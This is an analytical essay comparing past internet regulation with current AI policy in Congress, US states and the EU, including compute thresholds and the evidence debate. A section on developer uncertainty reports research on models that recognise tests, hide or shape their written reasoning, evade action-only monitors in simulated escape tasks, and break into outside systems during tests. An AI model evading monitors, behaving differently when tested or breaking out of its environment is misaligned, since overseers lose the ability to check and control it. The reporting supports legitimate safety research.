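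The forums were closed to the public, and at the first one senators could not question the guests aloud. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that this let technology billionaires lobby the Senate in private. Schumer wanted a frank discussion without members performing for the cameras, and the Zuckerberg hearing suggests that his concern was reasonable. But closing the forums also made it harder for outsiders to correct any mistakes the executives made. In May 2024 the four senators published a "roadmap" in which they called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and left most of the lawmaking to committees.

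The House set up a task force in February 2024 with twelve members from each party. Its chairman, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, has a master's degree in AI, and Ted Lieu, the senior Democrat, studied computer science. They consulted more than a hundred experts and in December published 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The task force favoured regulating AI step by step, mainly through the agencies that already oversee particular industries. Congress had prepared far less before passing the indecency ban, but the task force's mandate expired with that Congress a few weeks after the report. In December 2025 House Democrats formed their own AI commission, which can advise Democratic members but can't easily build trust with Republicans.

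Many members of Congress still feel unprepared. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has said Congress must "dramatically increase" its base knowledge to legislate meaningfully on AI. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices may use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate. Critics quoted in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) think politicians can't grasp how fast AI is changing unless they use it.

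Trying the tools would surely help members understand what the tools can do, but it would teach them less about how to write a law, as Stevens's long experience with computers suggests.

The October 2026 bill, sponsored by Obernolte and others, would create a Congressional Office of Technology with a job similar to the old office's. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) explains that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year.

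The two-week deadline addresses the most common complaint about the old office. Two weeks is enough time to tell a committee that a definition makes no sense or that a proposed age check doesn't exist yet, but not to convene people who disagree and test their claims, which is how the old office earned its reputation. The Congressional Research Service already gives quick answers. Borrowed staff would bring recent knowledge, but some would presumably come from companies that Congress wants to regulate and return to them a year later.

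Congress does not need a new law to reopen the old office, because it never repealed the 1972 act and would only have to provide the money. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. The most recent request was also for $6 million, just over a quarter of the old office's last full budget, without adjusting for inflation. The new bill doesn't specify any funding, and Congress had about two months left to pass it when the sponsors introduced it.

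## Is the regulation of AI following the same course?

By December 2026, Congress had been debating AI for more than three years and had passed one law aimed directly at its misuse, a law against publishing intimate images without consent. California, New York and Illinois had passed broader laws on the most powerful AI models. The European Union (EU) had passed a law covering AI in general and then postponed much of it.

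The regulation of AI resembles that of the internet in some ways. A president's order lasted only until the other party took office, much as the net neutrality rules did, and several of the new rules rely on a technical figure that is quickly becoming outdated. But legislators began paying attention to AI very early, partly because many of them thought they had failed in regulating the internet.

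### A second chance

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate subcommittee questioned the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened by playing a recording of software imitating his voice as it read remarks written by ChatGPT. He said Congress had faced the same choice over social media, and "we failed to seize that moment." Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, recalled that Congress had been inclined to stay out of the way of the early online platforms.

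The people at the hearing agreed much more about the past than about a remedy. Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought it might be simpler to let people sue the companies that harmed them. Congress has adopted none of these ideas.

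Blumenthal's account of social media was also only partly right. Congress did neglect privacy for years, but the 2022 privacy bill failed partly because of a dispute over whether a federal rule should override stronger state ones. The same dispute has since held up legislation on AI.

### An order that lasted fifteen months

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI without waiting for Congress. The order relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training and the results of its safety tests.

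An executive order doesn't need to get through a committee, a conference or a 60-vote threshold in the Senate, but the next president can cancel it with a signature. Donald Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports regular, but had not finished it by then.

Trump's own measures have been just as easy to change. His June 2026 order encouraged developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The same month, his administration used export controls to restrict access to a new model. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that officials were deciding company by company who could have it. "No law. No process. No oversight,"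 she said, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### What Congress has passed

The one law is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove such images after a complaint. Tikhonovsky, in *President Trump Signs AI Deepfake Act into Law*, calls it the first American law to substantially regulate a type of AI-generated content, and notes that Congress passed it almost unanimously.

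Congress acted late. People had been making fake pornography of real women with AI since about 2017, and the states had already passed more than a hundred laws on deepfakes, according to MultiState's *Congress Follows the States in Criminalizing Sexual Deepfakes*. It was also an unusually easy case for Congress, because the victims were sympathetic, the big platforms supported the bill, and the main objections came from civil liberties groups worried about false complaints.

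The law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed no other enacted law as of August 2026. Annual defence bills have also set rules for how the Pentagon buys and uses AI, but they put few duties on anyone else. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, after several heads of AI companies had asked for government oversight. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only thing Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak measure on AI's electricity costs. In December, bills on subjects from copyright to emergency shutdown were still in committee.

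### The fight over state laws

Congress has put more effort into deciding whether states may regulate AI. On 22 May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget package that would have stopped them from doing so for ten years.

The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if its provisions are really about money. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on new federal broadband funds. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him, but changed her mind a day later and proposed removing the moratorium from the bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

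The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) calls the vote a "stunning 99-1 defeat" for the big technology companies. They did lose, but the count greatly overstates how united the Senate was. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain from voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

Less than five months later, Republican leaders were looking for another bill to attach the ban to (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered the annual defence bill but had to drop the idea. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so he still needed Congress. In March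 2026 the White House published a framework for such a law and asked Congress to pass it by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

The most serious attempt at a bargain came in June, when Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the House's AI task force, and Trahan published a 269-page draft. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In return, the leading developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and submit to independent audits twice a year. The draft offered each party something it wanted, but Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat undercut it, and NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) says that leaders of both parties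 greeted it "with a shrug".

### What each side takes from the internet

Supporters of preemption cite the 1990s. At a hearing in May 2025, Cruz praised the light touch that President Clinton and a Republican Congress took to the internet, and promised a bill modelled on their approach "at the dawn of the internet". He introduced the bill in September, on the day of the Senate Commerce Committee hearing published as *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026). The bill would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules while they test AI products.

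Adam Thierer, the critic of the pacing problem, had already suggested a closer model for the moratorium. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" for AI modeled on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998.

Neither precedent restricted states as much as the proposal it is meant to support. The 1998 act stopped states from imposing certain taxes, and Section 230 overrode state law mainly on liability for what other people post. States could still pass laws on online privacy, fraud and data security, and California did so repeatedly. The House's moratorium would have stopped most state regulation of AI for a decade, with no federal rules to replace it. The tax moratorium is also a discouraging example of a learning period, since Congress kept extending it regardless of the evidence. Nobody has established that regulatory restraint made the American internet industry so large.

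Supporters have a better argument about the number of jurisdictions. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, told an audience in March 2026 that companies could not "have a framework for 50 different states and really survive". She was exaggerating, since companies already comply with fifty sets of state laws on many other subjects, but a small firm would find it expensive to follow several inconsistent rules on how to test a model. Supporters also often mention that state legislators introduce more than a thousand AI bills a year, but most of those bills fail, and many of the rest deal with deepfakes or the state's own use of AI.

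Opponents cite social media. Blackburn explained that she changed her mind because Congress still had not passed its bills on privacy and children's online safety. Until it did, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She does not oppose federal preemption in itself, and in 2026 she published her own 291-page draft of a national AI law.

This is a fair reading of what happened with privacy. Congress promised for more than twenty years to consider a general law, and Californians have one only because their state passed it in 2018. It is less clear that state laws would have prevented the other harms of social media, because courts have blocked several states' rules for platforms under the First Amendment. Some AI laws could face the same problem, though a duty to report a security incident restricts speech much less than a duty to remove posts.

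People who hold no public office also draw on the precedent. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Nuala O'Connor, a former chief counsel at Walmart, contrasts AI with the "move fast and break things" era and says citizens now want restraint and accountability from the start.

### Three state laws and an accord

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

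SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its strictest requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It does not set a standard for how safe a model has to be or require an official to approve a release.

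New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

California introduced its reporting duty reasonably early. The duty was in force before the summer of 2026, when companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. In November 2026 Newsom published further recommendations on AI safety, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised legislation in January, according to Newsroom America.

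The Trump administration prefers agreements with AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord covers internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it is voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance welcomed it as a way to work with the companies instead of regulating them.

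The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to some:

- By 31 December 2026 each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House's words (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They respond directly to the summer's break-ins and came within months, far faster than any statute could have. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company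 that misses a date faces no penalty under the accord. Clinton's 1997 Framework relied on the same kind of promise from companies to protect privacy, and the government did nothing when they fell short.

### A European law that ChatGPT overtook

The EU started earlier than any American legislature. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. It put few or no duties on most other uses.

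This scheme suited programs built for one job but was a poor fit for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot know whether a customer will use them to write advertisements or to reject job applicants. The 2021 draft put no duties on the developers of general-purpose models, although OpenAI had made one, GPT-3, available to selected customers the previous summer.

The EU was already debating rules for general-purpose AI when ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so the surprise people often describe was mostly about the chatbot's popularity. Campaigners had asked for such rules in 2021. Slovenia, which then chaired the national governments' negotiations, wrote a draft that largely exempted general-purpose AI. France took over in January 2022 and wrote one that covered it. The governments agreed on a joint position six days after ChatGPT's release, and it included general-purpose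 AI but left the actual requirements for later.

ChatGPT turned the regulation of large AI models from a technical side issue into the main one. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the models' developers. That November the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these developers and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising young company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that the rules would have covered. By this time the negotiators all knew what the models could do, but they disagreed about whether restraining its own developers would harm Europe too much. They settled the question only after three days of talks that December.

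The new chapter has two tiers of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, thirty-two months after ChatGPT's release.

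The high-risk rules, the original core of the law, will take effect even later. They were due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. The EU then moved the main date to December 2027 and the date for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices to August 2028. Companies will therefore not have to follow the high-risk rules until more than six and a half years after the Commission drafted them.

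The EU had a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, partly because engineers had no settled methods for testing such things as an AI system's accuracy or bias. Lobbying by businesses probably made the decision easier. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

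### How a compute threshold ages

To decide which models carry systemic risk, the EU started from a number. The act presumes that a model belongs in the higher tier if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

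6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

That is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half of California's.

A compute threshold is practical because developers know roughly how much computation they will use before training begins, when nobody yet knows for certain what the model will be able to do. The amount is also hard to dispute, and the threshold exempts almost all small companies and universities. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter for picking out models to inspect more closely. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued the same year that the link between computation and risk was too loose and changeable for the thresholds to work.

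As the threshold ages, it can come to cover too many models or too few. Companies spend more on training every year, so a fixed threshold covers more models. When EU negotiators agreed on 10^25, only one or two known models exceeded it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty. The law may then impose heavy duties on models that are no longer near the most capable.

Developers also learn to get the same performance from less computation, so a capability that once lay above the threshold slips below it. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations needs

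10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

two years later. Measured rates are close to this assumption but very uncertain. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range from five months to fourteen.

| Time to halve | Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after two years to match a 10^26 model |
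|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 |

Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. At the middle rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

Research from 2025 has widened the uncertainty. Epoch AI compared models across many tests and found somewhat faster progress than before. Researchers at MIT found that much of the measured gain appears only in very large models, and that small ones have improved far more slowly. If that is right, the table exaggerates how quickly a small developer can catch up.

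One pair of models shows how large the effect can be. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which matched or beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests the company reported. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek had used less than a tenth of Meta's computation, five months later, and its model fell below both thresholds. (Meta had chosen a simple design that was not especially economical, so the comparison flatters DeepSeek a little.)

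Since late 2024, developers have also improved models by letting them compute for longer before they answer. A threshold based on training does not count that computation.

### Who can change the number

Officials could easily have raised the 40-bit limit on exported encryption, but for years they chose not to. The AI rules all provide for changing their figures when those become outdated, though in quite different ways.

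| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023) | 10^26 | The Commerce Department, until Trump revoked the order |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the national governments object |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | The state legislature |

The European arrangement is the most flexible. The act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the higher tier, based on its test results, number of users and similar evidence. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case for reclassifying a model.

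In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but it cannot change them itself. The bill that Newsom vetoed would have let a state agency reset the threshold from 2027, and the legislature left that power out of SB 53. Its members may want to keep control of who has to comply, which is a respectable reason, but future legislatures will have to find time to amend the law every few years.

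More efficient training does not make it easier to earn $500 million, so the largest companies will remain above the revenue threshold. But a small company with a very capable model would escape the heaviest duties, and such companies become more likely as training gets cheaper.

### Ignorance or disagreement?

Some observers think the American government does not understand what it is dealing with. Max Stier, who runs the Partnership for Public Service, which works to improve the federal government, said in the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that political leaders' signals were "not representing an understanding of the crisis". Trump called the safety warnings a "hoax" in September 2026 and signed the accord later that month. He may have learned more in that time, or the warnings may have become too popular to dismiss.

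For most of Congress, disagreement explains more than a lack of technical knowledge does. By the middle of that September, the party leaders in the House had all heard the same warnings from the same company heads. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, said that companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and that a moratorium would cost America its lead over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for "decisive congressional action immediately". The two men disagreed about China, the risks worth taking and what government is for, so a briefing on how the models work would not have settled the argument.

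Obernolte's experience supports the same conclusion. He knew the subject well and wrote his bill with a Democrat, but he still could not get either party's leaders to take it up. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who run a centre on AI policy, blame the Senate's slow start on Chuck Schumer's decision to hold his 2023 forums behind closed doors, which they call "a consequential mistake" (*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, 2026). They are probably right that this cost the Senate some public trust, but the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published fared no better.

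Ordinary political interests also delay a bill, whether or not its supporters understand the subject. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that by late 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million to oppose state AI rules and support friendly candidates. In September 2026, according to NPR, many Democrats were also content to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber by January.

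Real ignorance has done more damage to the details of AI regulation. The EU drafted a law for single-purpose programs just as general-purpose ones were arriving. Its standards bodies could not specify tests for qualities that nobody had agreed how to measure. Everyone who drafted a compute threshold had to guess how fast efficiency would improve. None of these people were careless, and better-briefed legislators would have faced most of the same gaps in knowledge, because the experts had them too.

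It is too early to say whether American lawmakers have their facts wrong, since Congress has passed so little. It is also unclear how late they are, because that depends on the starting point. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". If the break-ins of summer 2026 were that moment, Congress was only a few months behind at the end of 2026, though it was three and a half years behind if the delay is counted from the hearing at which Blumenthal promised to do better.

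Senators have begun to compete over who would act faster on AI. In a letter of 19 November 2026, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and proposed a special committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, replied with a plan for enforceable rules now and a longer-term framework "capable of keeping pace" with the technology (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

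They will have more votes from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. But Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate, and neither majority is near the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Any AI law before 2029 will therefore probably need some Republican senators and Trump's signature, and both will want it to address preemption.

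## Where does the comparison between the internet and AI break down?

In 2006, Ted Stevens misunderstood why his email was late. He could have asked an engineer to explain the delay, because people had designed the internet and published its rules.

Nobody can explain a large AI model in that way, including the company that made it. Its behaviour comes from a training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well, not from code that developers write line by line. What the model learns is scattered across those numbers. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. Methods for looking inside a model exist, but they rely on major simplifying assumptions and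 can mislead people who use them badly.

The internet and AI differ in how well engineers understand the technology, not in how well they can predict its effects on society. Engineers in 1995 could explain a packet, but they probably could not have warned Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden about feeds that select posts to hold a user's attention. With AI, both the social effects and the behaviour of the system are uncertain.

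### What developers don't know about their own models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a long assessment of the risks from the company's Claude models. In its section on limitations, one heading is "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe", and another covers the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company thinks. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of the danger from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low".

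METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called its case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Still, if models are safe mostly because their capabilities are limited, there is less reason for reassurance as they improve.

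In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported a related problem, that models are becoming harder to monitor. Companies often use one model to watch another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes out as it plans. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI had predicted some of this in May, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute expected. In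 several of these tests, the researchers had instructed the model to misbehave, so the results show what models can do but not how often they do it unprompted.

### Who holds the knowledge

The judges who first heard the challenge to Exon's ban learned how the internet worked in five days. But much of the equivalent knowledge about AI is inside a few companies, which know what data they used, what went wrong during training and how their unreleased models perform.

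AI companies can give outsiders access to internal evidence, but with restrictions. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might have helped competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check them. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw everything were unsure what it showed.

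In the 1990s the National Research Council's committee decided that Congress could debate encryption without the NSA's secrets. That is harder to say about AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks companies and investigators have to produce far more concrete evidence before auditors can do much.

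All this is a reason to require disclosure early, because waiting will not bring the information out. It is also a reason to hold off on writing detailed safety standards, since legislators would be specifying things that developers themselves don't understand.

### A handful of companies

A 1996 law about online speech had to cover anyone who posted, whereas very few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars and estimate that it has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Almost 65 percent of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States, and another 24 percent from China. This concentration makes early action much more practical than it was for the internet, because a law can cover most frontier models by regulating a few firms that have large legal teams.

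However, a rule that binds only the leading companies may cover their models' capabilities for only about half a year before other people have similar tools. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anybody can download and run the models. AISI compared these "open-weight" models with closed ones on hacking tasks. Two recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

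Concentration also makes a mistake more damaging. Hospitals, banks and schools may all use applications built on the same model, so a single flaw can appear in all of them at once.

### How fast the facts change

The internet grew quickly, but its basic workings changed little. An explanation of packets and routers that would have helped Exon in 1995 would still have helped Stevens in 2006.

An explanation of what AI can do goes out of date much sooner. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went from those that take a person under ten minutes to some that take about half an hour. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and were getting harder to measure.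 The leaders of the international survey had already begun publishing updates between annual reports because "a single annual report" could not keep up, as they wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

A legislature that waits for solid evidence will therefore tend to get evidence about old models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that models Anthropic had in mid-July might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research. METR published that conclusion in November, almost four months later.

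The speed of AI development makes it riskier to delay regulation, but it also makes specific laws go out of date sooner. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption became outdated when only computing power was changing. A statute that describes how today's models behave would probably become outdated even faster.

### What people can undo

Some harms on the internet were irreversible. Kenneth Zeran could not undo the posts that brought him death threats, and nobody can retrieve every copy of an intimate photograph. But these harms affected particular people and did not give anyone a new capability.

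A developer's control over an AI model depends on how it releases the model. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw it. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, because people keep their own copies and can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering dangerous material out of the training data was up to ten times as effective against such retraining as defences added later. The best time to address dangerous knowledge is therefore before training starts, when people know least about the finished model.

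No one can recall an open-weight model after its release. This is the strongest reason to act earlier on AI than on the internet, because legislators can repeal an excessive restriction, even if they are slow to do it. But it applies to a small class of models. Most open-weight models are not dangerous, and researchers, small companies and poorer countries depend on them.

### What the companies want

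The software industry fought the export controls of the 1990s, and internet companies later split over net neutrality. AI companies, by contrast, have often asked to be regulated, as Sam Altman did in 2023. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

AI companies have a mixed record on regulation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the company played a key role in California's SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But Anthropic also circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces Amodei's defence of the company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the leaked draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" for that reason. Other parts of the industry have paid for a campaign against state rules.

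Companies' requests for regulation make it politically easier to legislate early. They are also some evidence that the danger is real, since firms rarely ask for restrictions on a harmless product. But a company can sincerely want regulation and still draft a rule that suits itself, and early on few people outside the industry know enough to notice.

### The evidence dilemma

AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious damage.

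Bengio and colleagues describe what looks like Collingridge's dilemma with a shorter timetable. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, but they also warn about "entrenching ineffective interventions". The history of American technology law supports their warning, most clearly in the 1996 categories that Congress has never updated for broadband.

The dilemma is hardest to escape when the first conclusive evidence of a danger would be the disaster itself. It is much milder for a measure that imposes little burden and produces evidence, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

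### How much evidence should regulators need?

In 2024 seventeen researchers published an article calling for "science- and evidence-based AI policy". They thought the risks should meet a high standard of proof before policymakers pursued "highly committal" measures. Gavin Newsom used similar language that year when he vetoed California's first bill on powerful models. So did Zoe Lofgren, the House member who had taken the engineers' side over the piracy bill. She and several colleagues wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

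Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing regulation until researchers understood AI's *marginal* risk, meaning the danger it poses beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

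Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a demand for evidence sounds neutral but isn't, because of how the evidence comes into being:

- Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had caused it.
- Some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily count a model's openly bigoted statements, but its subtler biases are harder to detect.
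- A good record proves little about rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.
- Industry pays for much of the research. Five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that the article did not disclose, including a vice president at Meta.

They also compare recent statements about AI with what defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels said decades ago, and the wording is uncomfortably similar.

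The point about disclosure is convincing, and METR's experience with redactions strengthens it. The comparison with tobacco is weaker. Tobacco companies asked for more proof when there was already plenty, but people also ask for proof when an alarm is exaggerated or a remedy is bad. In 1995 Patrick Leahy was right to want the government to study online pornography before Congress banned anything.

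The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The seventeen researchers reserved their high standard of evidence for highly committal policy and supported testing and incident reporting, while Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that make companies produce evidence. They still disagree about rules that restrict what a company may build or release. For such rules, it seems sensible to ask for more evidence when the rule is more burdensome and harder to reverse, and to accept less when the harm would be irreversible. People who agree on this principle can still disagree about a particular model because they estimate the harm differently.

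### What California took from history

After vetoing the 2024 bill, Newsom asked three scholars for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, published in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani was also the first author of the article by the seventeen researchers, but the California report takes a broad view of evidence. It counts simulations, tests by simulated attackers and historical cases as well as harms that have already happened, on the grounds that the science of AI is too immature for the trials used in medicine.

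Bommasani and colleagues infer from the early internet that early choices about a technology's design and governance can shape it for decades, so policymakers should assess risks while those choices are still open. For example, engineers were still adding protection against forged addresses to the internet's address system in 2011.

But the internet also shows how hard it is to know which early choice is right. A network that checked everyone's identity from the start would have made Exon's ban much easier to obey and anonymous speech much harder. Early laws, including bad ones, also tend to last, just as early design choices do.

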